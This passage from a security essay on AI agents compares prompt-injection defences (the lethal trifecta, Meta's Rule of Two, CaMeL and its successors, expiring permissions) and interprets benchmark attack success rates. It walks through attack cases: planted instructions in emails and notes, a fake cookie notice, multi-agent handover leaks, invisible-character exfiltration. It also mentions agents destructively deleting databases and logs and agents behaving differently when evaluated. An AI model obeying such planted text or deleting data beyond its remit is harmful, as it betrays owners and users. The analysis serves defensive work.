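In an essay that Willison discusses, Rehberger describes how relying on a good record can go wrong. He borrows the idea of the "normalization of deviance" from Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. An organisation that breaks its safety rules and gets away with it comes to regard the breach as normal. Companies that deploy agents can make the same mistake if they take the absence of a successful attack as proof of security. Even a long period without one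 may only mean that no capable attacker has tried. The problem is worst where losses are rare but huge, because a record can look perfect until the first loss.

Anthropic does not claim that agents are ready to act autonomously when the stakes are high, and says it avoids strong prescriptions because the evidence is so new. It also sells these agents and earns more when people use them more.

### What the six agencies recommend

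The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate led in May 2026 has the backing of several governments but no legal force. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* lists the partners as the Canadian centre, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

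The agencies' basic rule is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. For repetitive work, they suggest first considering simpler solutions, including dropping a process that has little value. The agencies' position is close to AI Now's, but it limits agents by task and allows them to work on untrusted data when the stakes are low.

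The agencies illustrate the danger of broad access with a hypothetical agent that installs security updates on a company's devices, and which the company allows to change files almost anywhere. A malicious insider asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, along with any record of an intrusion, because it has the authority to do so even though the insider does not.

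Most of the document explains how to run agents safely, and this advice extends well beyond low-risk tasks. The agencies address operators of critical infrastructure directly and observe that agents increasingly work in that sector and in defence. They recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes and that a person also approve those with high stakes, although an organisation that strictly followed the basic rule would have no high-stakes agent actions to approve.

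The section on "progressive deployment" largely resolves this tension. An organisation starts an agent on clearly defined, low-risk tasks, with restricted tools or in a sandbox. It keeps evaluating the agent and grants more access and independence in phases. If the agent fails, the organisation takes some of that access away. This step distinguishes progressive deployment from the habit Rehberger warns about, which is simply trusting agents more over time.

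Several other recommendations serve to keep each phase within bounds:

- System designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, and the agent has no say in the matter.
- A person approves any action with a high impact before it takes effect, and reviews every request to delete logs.
- An agent approved for low-risk work cannot move on to riskier work by itself.
- High-risk agents run in separate environments, and the organisation can return an agent to an earlier version that behaved well.

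The rule about who decides on approvals appears stricter than OpenAI's practice with Dots, which seems to leave part of that decision to the model.

Phased deployment depends on knowing when an agent has earned more access, and the agencies say nobody can yet measure this well. They warn that evaluation results can shift with small changes in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real conditions. They judge that these gaps make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Agents may also behave differently when they are under evaluation. An organisation can therefore follow the procedure carefully and still give an agent more access too soon. The agencies advise assuming that agents may behave unexpectedly, and putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until evaluation methods mature. In practice this brings them close to Willison's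 position, because the limits around the agent have to work even when the evaluation was wrong.

### Where the answers part

None of these authors recommends high-stakes autonomy today. They disagree about how much autonomy to allow in the meantime and what could ever justify more, and these disagreements stem from five questions.

AI Now says that the design of language models prevents developers from making hijacks rare enough for owners to ignore, while Anthropic reports steady progress and near-perfect test results. Whether owners can ignore hijacks also depends on the stakes, since a hijack rate that the owner of the capped refund agent could ignore might ruin the owner of the uncapped one. Much of the appeal of Willison's approach is that it does not require knowing whether developers can make hijacks that rare, but if hijacks did become negligible, some of his restrictions would do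 more harm than good.

Willison's approach depends far more on whether sandboxes hold. If the agent can escape, an owner who expected to lose at most one container has seriously underestimated the possible loss. He calls frontier models "astonishingly effective" at finding ways through firewalls when they trust the source of their instructions. He gives this as a reason to keep dangerous tools and data away from agents, but the same skill also threatens the network restrictions his sandboxes use.

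The sources split along different lines on the value of human approval. The agencies require it for high-impact actions, and Mitchell and colleagues regard human judgement as essential for high-stakes decisions. AI Now expects tired reviewers to let attacks through. Anthropic would replace most approvals with monitoring and the power to intervene, but this works only if there is time to intervene, and there wasn't at PocketOS.

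People also disagree about whether owners in each field can cap or undo the losses. A company can cap payments, and some argue that insurers could price the remaining risk, but a false command to a power grid could cause injuries before anyone reverses it. Where no cap or remedy exists, Willison's rule excludes the agent, as AI Now's does. Someone who accepts his reasoning could therefore let agents trade with a small fixed budget but refuse to let them operate a substation.

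Finally, gradual expansion requires some way to show that an agent is ready before it receives more authority. The agencies consider existing evaluations too weak for this, and Anthropic says that tests before release cannot fully predict how an agent will behave in use. Both therefore want to keep learning from agents at work. That is reasonable where mistakes do little damage. A grid operator cannot risk blackouts to learn how an agent behaves, so it would need evidence from simulations, closely supervised trials or lower-stakes work, and some reason to believe that the results would apply to the grid.

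## Designs that limit what a hijacked agent can do

An owner who cannot yet show that an agent is ready for more access can still limit the damage from a hijack. Several designs do this without relying on the model to resist the attack. The simplest withhold one capability from the agent, and more complex ones keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

### Taking away one of three capabilities

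An owner can judge whether a hijacked agent could leak data by checking for the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) shows how easily an agent acquires all three. An inbox supplies both private data and untrusted content, because anyone can write to it. Almost any connection can serve as the way out, including an image request or a link that the user clicks. A single GitHub connector had all three, because it could read bug reports from strangers, access private code and submit proposed changes that exposed what it had read.

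When researchers report such an attack, the vendor usually blocks the route by which data could leave. No vendor can do that for users who combine tools from several suppliers, so Willison advises them to avoid the "lethal trifecta" altogether. In August 2026 Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar suggested that the company's test results for auto mode amounted to "defeating the lethal trifecta", but Willison was not yet convinced.

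Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from leaks to other kinds of damage. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, it allows an unsupervised agent at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: the agent processes untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have a person approve its actions, or some equally reliable check.

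Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant that summarises new mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. A spam message contains instructions for the assistant to collect private emails and forward them to the attacker. Removing any one property stops the attack, but the drawbacks differ greatly depending on which one is removed.

Without A, the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders. It ignores all strangers, including new customers. An attacker who takes over a friend's account can still reach it. Without B, it cannot access the real inbox, so it cannot do its job. Without C, it can read everything and draft replies, but it sends them only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked them. Most users will have to give up C.

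Removing C requires checking outgoing mail and also preventing the assistant from deleting or moving messages by itself, or loading web addresses that could carry data out. Allowing mail only to trusted recipients still leaves a gap. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that a hijacked assistant could write to the user's coworker and ask them to ignore a security alert.

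An agent can swap one pair of properties for another during a task. For example, it could research a topic on the open web, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening internal systems. Starting a new session also removes untrusted text, but only if the agent carries nothing over. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that planted instructions can stay in an agent's memory and reappear in later decisions.

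An agent with only two of the three properties can still do harm. Meta's original diagram labelled these pairs "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that an agent that processes untrusted input (A) and can change state or communicate externally (C) could cause damage even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter, such as files in a sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

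Given this reply, the rule still holds, but the owner has to work out what the agent can actually reach. Cline misjudged this with the agent it used to sort bug reports.

An agent with B and C can still do damage by mistake. Meta's example of such an agent is a coding agent that changes production systems with little human involvement and reads only material from trusted authors. That restriction keeps attackers out, but the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so without being attacked. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not address agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges.

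### How CaMeL keeps instructions apart from data

Some tasks need all three properties. For these, Willison proposed in 2023 splitting the agent into two models, a design he named Dual LLM. A privileged model plans the work and uses the tools but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Its answers are stored in named variables, which the privileged model can use in its plan without reading their contents.

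An attacker can no longer add actions to the plan, but can still corrupt the values that the actions use. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits researchers at Google DeepMind with spotting this flaw. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., March 2025) presents CaMeL, a system designed to fix it.

In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a complete program, written in a restricted version of Python, before the agent opens any untrusted data. An interpreter, which is ordinary software with no AI in it, then runs the program and calls the tools.

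The interpreter also labels every value with where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). It tracks which values it derived from which others, so anything extracted from an untrusted file also counts as untrusted. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short function that inspects the labels and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. An attacker has edited the notes.

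| Step | What happens | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | The privileged model writes the program from the request alone | Nothing |
| 2. Find the notes | The interpreter fetches the file and labels it untrusted | The contents of the notes |
| 3. Extract the details | The quarantined model returns a document name and an address, both labelled as coming from the notes | Either value |
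| 4. Fetch the document | The interpreter fetches the named file, whose label lists its permitted readers | Which file it fetches |
| 5. Send the email | A policy checks the recipient and the file's readers before the email tool runs | Nothing in the policy |

An attacker who hijacks the quarantined model might make it return their own address instead of Bob's. When the program tries to send the email, a policy that allows only known addresses blocks it or prompts the user. The attacker might instead leave the address alone and replace the document's name with that of the payroll file. Bob is a known recipient, but he is not among that file's permitted readers, so the policy blocks this email too.

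Without the policies, the attacker could redirect the document to any address, but still could not make the agent delete files, because the program has no such step. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of such agents, includes a similar case, in which an address keeps its untrusted label after the quarantined model extracts it from an email.

Someone has to write these policies and keep them up to date, which the CaMeL paper describes as a serious limitation. A strict policy may also trigger so many approval requests that users stop reading them.

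### What CaMeL costs, and what later work improved

The usual test for these defences is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, chat and travel software, along with planted attacks. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that the original CaMeL system completed 67 per cent of the tasks. They think many failures occurred because it treated all untrusted data as equally risky, and they propose light checks for reading calendars and strict ones for wire transfers.

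A later test found a much larger loss of usefulness. In June 2026, *SecureClaw* (2026) reported that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own rival system completed 59. The researchers had adapted CaMeL's published code to fit their test, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier result.

Some of CaMeL's drawbacks come from planning without seeing tool outputs. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and then decide how to handle it, whereas CaMeL's planner has to know the format in advance. CaMeL also struggles when the steps of a task are in the untrusted data. It cannot safely obey a request to "do whatever the client's email asks", because the instructions are only in the email.

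More capable models lose less performance under CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested five models on 112 professional tasks that a lead agent divided among four specialists (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, October 2026). CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

They also ran 949 planted attacks against each model in a version of AgentDojo with several agents. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. Most of the improvement came from older models. The rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1 to 0.5 per cent, while GPT-5.5 had already resisted every attack without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might still hijack GPT-5.5. CaMeL's benefit for such a model is in blocking attacks that no benchmark contains, so a benchmark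 score is little help in judging whether CaMeL is worth the lost tasks.

The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. In a demonstration, a user asked a lead agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, a workplace chat service. A second agent fetched the records from a database, where an attacker had planted an instruction to email the records to an outside address. The lead agent put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to a third agent that handled notifications. That agent's planner treated the message as a trusted request and added the email to its plan. All three agents were running CaMeL, but without data policies.

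Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this gap exists in any hierarchy of two or more such agents where a tool returns untrusted data, provided users can ask for the relevant sequence of steps. Their fix gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that contains a tool's output. No attack succeeded against this version. The share of tasks completed fell by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

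CaMeL checks each action just before it happens, so an agent may work on a task for an hour before a check finds that the last step breaks a rule. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the whole program before it runs. It turns the program into a map of every path the agent could take, then uses a model checker, a tool that searches such maps exhaustively, to look for violations.

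Suppose a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If a plan contains a path that disconnects one without approval, CaMeLoT returns that path to the planner, which can add the approval step. Its map of the plan simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans.

CaMeL originally worked only with tools that have clearly named functions, such as "send email". *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner cannot see the screen, so its programs have to handle whatever might appear there. They average 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with about 52 lines and four branches on AgentDojo. On a test of everyday computer tasks, the system kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models.

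These longer programs give attackers more branches to exploit. Most plans for browsing the web include a step that looks for a cookie notice and closes it. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, so that the agent's click took it to the attacker's site. The agent followed its plan correctly but misread the screen. Policies are little help because the same click command can close a notice or delete a file.

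*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes checking the requests that result from the agent's clicks. Its system, COBRA, uses an approved map of a website to distinguish between different operations on it, but cannot check the meaning of free text inside a valid request.

### Simpler designs for narrower jobs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so they ask what useful work a more restricted agent could do safely. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six design patterns that apply this principle to varying degrees. Two are the Dual LLM design and its extension into a full program, as in CaMeL, and the other four are simpler.

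| Pattern | How it works | Example | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A shop's chatbot links customers to their last order | Trigger another action on the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any data | An assistant emails today's calendar to the user's boss | Change the text of the email |
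| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | An agent collects this month's invoices | Get a file wrongly counted as an invoice |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | A chatbot quotes the price of a car | Influence the search, but not the wording of the reply |

The best design depends on the job. In one case study, an assistant sorts a user's files. An action selector makes it immune to instructions in the files because the model never reads them, but the assistant loses most of its ability to search by meaning.

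Plan-then-execute seems more practical, since the agent could commit to two harmless commands, one to find files and one to move them. But a planted instruction could make the agent use the same commands to find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. Map-reduce is safer here because each model sees one file and can only assign it to a category from a fixed list, so a malicious file can at worst end up in the wrong place.

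### Narrow permissions that expire

Least privilege is the long-standing security principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. Short-lived credentials add a time limit, so a password or access token stops working after a few minutes or when the task ends. The Frontier Model Forum recommends limiting agents to the tools and data they need. It also suggests granting permissions for a single task and revoking them immediately afterwards, though it treats this as an open research question.

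Narrow permissions reduce the worst-case loss by limiting the damage each action can do, while expiry reduces it by limiting the time available. The deletion at PocketOS would have been possible even with a token that lasted one minute, but not with one that lacked permission to delete databases.

Expiry would have mattered more at Cline, where staff failed to delete an exposed credential. If the credential had been valid for only an hour, that mistake would probably have done no harm.

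Expiry also has drawbacks. If an agent updates a calendar from the inbox every day, someone or something has to renew its access each morning. If the agent can renew its own credentials on request, it can still do so after being hijacked. A valid credential is also little guide to what its holder should be doing with it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to check on whose behalf an agent is acting and whether its actions stay within the task.

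When an agent loses a permission can matter as much as which permission it loses. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an assistant that looks up its user's account number, reads an email and writes a summary. The email contains an instruction to open a web address that includes the account number, which would send the number to the attacker. The attack fails if a monitor outside the model removes web access as soon as the assistant opens the email.

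Dongol proved a general version of this result and checked the proof by computer. The agent follows a plan fixed in advance, and when it first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently removes every tool that an injection could use. The attacker then learns no more from the messages they receive than they could have learned without the injection. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single action and that the attacker's timing does not depend on the secrets.

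Removing the sending tool even just after the agent reads the email can be too late, because an attacker can hijack the agent before the tool is gone. Even if the agent has not yet opened the confidential file, it may already hold other private data in its memory that it could send out.

Single-use permissions need similar care. Suppose a user approves a reply, and the approval lets the agent send one email. A hijacked agent could use that approval to send private data instead, and the real reply would fail. Tying the approval to the exact recipient and text prevents this.

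These guarantees can also block legitimate work. An assistant that loses its sending tool when it opens an email cannot answer that email. Dongol notes that a monitor that blocks everything would also count as secure, so owners have to measure separately whether the agent can still do its work.

### What these designs leave open

An attacker can sometimes succeed by giving the agent false information instead of an order. For example, an email might falsely claim that a supplier has changed its bank account. CaMeL's quarantined model would extract the new account number accurately, and a good policy would block the payment until the account was verified. But if the agent only summarises the email, no policy applies, and the user may make the payment. Tallam and Miller describe a document with a planted line telling the reader to forward the file to an outside address. An agent could repeat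 the line in its summary, and an employee might follow it. The remedy is to compare important claims with a source the attacker cannot edit, such as the company's record of its suppliers.

Harm can also come from actions that the owner has permitted. Dongol gives the example of an assistant that is allowed to send its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. A stranger can get the calendar by asking for a meeting, so preventing hijacks would not protect it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a hijacked assistant could also encode confidential information in an ordinary email reply using invisible characters, which even a careful user would not notice when approving the message.

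Tallam and Miller describe a subtler leak, in which a program repeats a harmless web request a number of times that depends on a secret, so counting the requests can reveal information about the secret. When the permitted action is a payment or a command to a machine, the owner needs a limit on the action itself, such as a spending cap or an independent safety control.

Overreach is harder for these designs to prevent because most of them treat the plan as trusted. CaMeL protects the planner from outsiders, but the planner is still a language model and can make bad decisions. If a user asks it to free up storage space, it might write a program that deletes the backups. Every value in that program could come from a trusted source, so a policy that only checks for untrusted data would allow it.

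Committing to a plan prevents some improvisation. At PocketOS, a fixed program would have stopped when the credentials failed, unless it already included a fallback. CaMeLoT could also reject any plan that deletes data without approval, but only if someone had already written that rule.

Narrow permissions require less foresight. If the agent's credentials cannot delete backups, the backups survive a hijack, a false report or a bad plan. If deleting backups is the agent's job, the owner has to instead keep a copy that the agent cannot reach, or have someone else approve each deletion.

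## Whether agents can be made too hard to hijack

Narrow permissions and the other protective designs make an agent somewhat less useful. An owner could drop many of them if attackers could almost never hijack the model. Developers have come much closer to this since early 2025, but people disagree about how far to trust the test results. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that make an agent do what the attacker wants.

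### The newest results

On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares models on 17 safety tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted prompt injection best, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. An attacker given 15 attempts got through 2.3 per cent of the time against Argon and 2.5 per cent against Carbon, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generally did worse. The figure for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3 per cent, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. An owner's choice of model can therefore change the risk about fortyfold.

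Most published figures come from developers, so an outside tester such as Gray Swan is useful, though it has close ties to the companies it tests. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among Gray Swan's clients. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public tests itself and keeps full editorial control over the findings.

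Developers publish their own results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out in September, ranks that model as the company's most robust so far on a Gray Swan benchmark of hijack attempts. However, when a safety filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead, and it is easier to hijack than Anthropic's newer models. Anthropic included this fallback in its tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* notes that the successor, Fable 5.2, also falls back on Opus 4.8.

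Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) gives the fullest figures, which are for Claude Opus 5. On the Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time, and an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time. For Opus 4.8 the figures were 0.5 and 5.5 per cent. With fifteen attempts, an attacker succeeded 16.5 per cent of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, and 20.0 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

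Gray Swan built this benchmark with Anthropic, other developers and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. Competitors looked for attacks in 28 scenarios where a hijacked agent would do something irreversible, such as destroying data or sending money. The benchmark keeps 1,130 of their attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. An ordinary malicious email would probably succeed less often than these, but nobody revised them after seeing how Opus 5 responded. Anthropic sets aside the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro because competitors had attacked that model in the competition that produced the benchmark, and a model is likely to look worse when people have searched for its particular weaknesses.

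By September the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios, so the July figure for Opus 5 and the December figures for Gemini 4 don't show which model is harder to hijack. The long-term direction is clearer. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that in a Gray Swan competition in March and April 2025, hidden instructions in websites, documents and emails worked 27.1 per cent of the time, and attackers broke all 22 models. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that no model was immune in a later competition either, when 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models.

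### The Trajectory Labs test

In July 2026 a second outside company, Trajectory Labs, compared the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI on 72 scenarios, running each ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, which is the result Anthropic reported in August. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 42 attempts (5.83 per cent) succeeded with OpenAI's automatic check, Auto-review, switched on.

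Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results in an announcement promoting auto mode. It did not see the 72 scenarios beforehand, which guards against the most obvious kind of bias. The attacks came from a search for weaknesses in Claude Opus 4.7, an older model outside the comparison, so none of the tested models faced attacks designed for them. Trajectory Labs connected both agents to a browser through its own software, which left out the protections in each company's browser products. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time the results appeared.

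The zero is weaker evidence for auto mode than it looks, because attacks on the Claude models rarely succeeded even without it. With the safeguards off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09 per cent of the time on average, or less than once in 720 attempts. Auto-review made a visible difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03 per cent of attacks succeeded without it. The test was also smaller than 720 attempts suggests, because repeating a scenario ten times gives less assurance than trying ten different ones.

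### What happens when attackers try again

A real attacker can keep trying, and small chances of success add up over repeated attempts, as they do over the steps of a long task. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is again 1 − (1 − p)^n. For Opus 5, with p at 0.2 per cent and n at 15, this gives about 3 per cent, compared with 2.0 per cent in the benchmark.

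The formula overshoots in other tests too, and can do so by a very wide margin. The table below includes two older models. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat and are for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, without safeguards.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
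|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a screen | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The likely reason is that some agents are much easier to hijack than others. Suppose that 98 out of 100 agents are immune to every attack on an attacker's list, while each attempt on the other two has a 10 per cent chance of working. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 0.2 per cent, as it was for Opus 5. After fifteen attempts on each agent, the attacker has hijacked about 1.6 per cent of them, and after a thousand, 2 per cent, which is the maximum. If every agent had instead had the same 0.2 per cent chance of being hijacked on each attempt, a thousand attempts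 on each would have hijacked about 86 of them.

This is good news for most owners but not for the owners of the two weak agents, and the average does not show who they are. The work an agent does seems to matter a lot. Without safeguards, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but it usually gave way within 200 attempts when it worked through a screen. With safeguards, it still gave way 57.1 per cent of the time when using a screen. The 2 per cent ceiling would also no longer hold if the attacker thought of a new attack.

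The number of attempts an owner should plan for depends on who can send the agent text. If an agent reads only documents from colleagues, an outsider may get a handful of chances, and the success rate for a single attempt is a reasonable guide to the risk. An agent that answers email from the public gives attackers as many chances as they like at almost no cost. If each email has a 0.2 per cent chance of working, an attacker has an even chance of success after about 350 emails. An owner can slow attackers down by limiting how many messages the agent accepts from one sender, although an attacker can use many addresses.

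Attackers can also send one message to many agents. If an email with a 0.2 per cent chance of success reached a million inboxes, it would hijack 2,000 agents on average. But agents that run on the same model share its weaknesses, so one email might hijack none of them and another might hijack nearly all. Anthropic warns that an attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, since the same email can compromise every agent that summarises it. A one-in-500 chance may be acceptable to an individual user, but the company that runs the service has to plan for thousands of hijacks at once.

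### Attackers who adapt

All the Gray Swan benchmark figures come from lists of existing attacks. An adaptive attack, which the attacker revises against the particular defence it faces, can succeed much more often. In May 2026 Anthropic published the results of an adaptive test on Opus 4.8 in 129 browser environments. VentureBeat reports that 31.5 per cent of attempts succeeded before safeguards. On Gray Swan's fixed list, only 0.5 per cent of single attempts succeeded against the same model. Part of the difference may arise because web browsing is harder to protect than the work in the Gray Swan scenarios, but an owner who relied on the lower figure could have underestimated the risk in a browser about sixtyfold.

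Opus 5 did far better two months later. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the success rate of browser attacks on it was 3.7 per cent without safeguards and zero across 129 scenarios with auto mode. Without safeguards, the smaller Sonnet 5 had a lower rate than Opus 5, at 0.93 per cent.

Auto mode has a classifier that checks actions and a separate layer that looks for hidden instructions in the text that reaches the model. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the action classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic reports that the classifier missed 12 per cent of the attacks at first and 7 per cent after improvements. Some of the attacks in the second round were new to Anthropic, so the gain did not come only from fixing known weaknesses.

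As a rough estimate, if the classifier missed 7 per cent of the attacks that got past Opus 5, the attack success rate would fall from 3.7 per cent to about 0.26 per cent, and a test with 129 scenarios would usually find no successes. But the two figures come from different tests, and multiplying them assumes that the model and the classifier fail independently. An attack that gets past the model because it resembles harmless text may well get past the classifier for the same reason.

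Three other efforts had more success against the defences:

- In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.
- In July 2026 the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents did not stop the attack by the AI Now Institute.
- In August Johann Rehberger reported an 80 per cent success rate, over a small number of runs, against Opus 5 in auto mode, as Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, relates.

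These three results do not all count equally against the low rates. Nasr and colleagues tested defences from before October 2025, and several generations of models have come out since. AI Now showed that an attack was possible but gave no success rate, so the rate could be one in two or one in a thousand. Rehberger's result is the hardest to dismiss because he tested a current product with its main safeguard on. The low rates do not cover his attack, because it used no hidden instructions, but that makes little difference to the owner of the computer. In a few of his runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

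### How far to trust the low rates

People who think hijacking is becoming manageable can point out that success rates have fallen against adaptive attackers as well as on fixed lists of attacks. The drop in browsers from 31.5 to 3.7 per cent is hard to explain if Anthropic had only taught its models to recognise known attacks. Companies already tolerate fraud and phishing that succeed at low rates. On this view, hijacking is becoming a similar risk, and an agent's owner should weigh the losses from it against the value of the agent's work.

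Sceptics reply that no fixed test can show that an agent is secure, because attackers choose what to try after they have seen the defence. Anthropic accepts much of this. Its Opus 5 system card warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and the company has stopped reporting an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had reached almost perfect scores. An adaptive test is better, but it is only as strong as the attacker that the developer builds for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar warning about the company's tests of how well its models behave, cautioning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

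Each side is mostly right about a different attacker. The measured rates are a fair guide to the risk from someone who sends the same known attack to millions of inboxes, because that person resembles the attacker in a fixed test. The rates may even be too high, since Gray Swan selected strong attacks. No published rate covers a skilled attacker who spends weeks on one valuable agent. That attacker's success depends on the time and money they put in, which grow with the value of what the agent can reach. A rate measured on a coding agent therefore does not apply to an agent with access to $20 million, even if both run on the same model.

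Owners also have trouble comparing suppliers. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, where higher is better, down from 0.998 for an earlier model. VentureBeat points out that this score covers only known attacks on a single type of system, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 31.5 per cent. Google published no figure in its system card for Gemini 3. Gray Swan's tracker should make comparison easier because it runs the same tests on every model. Results also depend on how an attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through chat but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content, which is how most attacks on agents would arrive.

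### Deployments that could tolerate these rates

The table shows what the rates mean in money for the two refund agents from the first section, one capped at $10,000 a day and the other with free use of $20 million. It assumes that the attacker makes the stated number of attempts in the day and, if one succeeds, takes everything within reach.

| Test result used as the daily chance of a hijack | Chance | Average loss, capped agent | Average loss, uncapped agent |
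|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, one attempt from a fixed list | 0.2% | $20 | $40,000 |
| Opus 5, fifteen attempts from a fixed list | 2.0% | $200 | $400,000 |
| Opus 5, adaptive attack in a browser, no safeguards | 3.7% | $370 | $740,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fifteen attempts from a fixed list | 20.0% | $2,000 | $4 million |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, fifteen attacks | 94.3% | $9,430 | $18.9 million |

A large shop might accept losing $20 or even $200 a day to hijacks if the agent saved more than that in wages. It would not accept losing $9,430 a day, although the cap works equally well in both cases. The cap keeps the loss on the worst day affordable, but the agent is worth running only if hijacks are also rare. Making agents harder to hijack therefore helps most where someone has already limited the damage.

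To keep its average loss to $100 a day, the uncapped agent could be hijacked on no more than one day in 200,000. The lowest rate in the table is 400 times that. An account as large as this agent's would also attract attackers who do not work from a fixed list of attacks.

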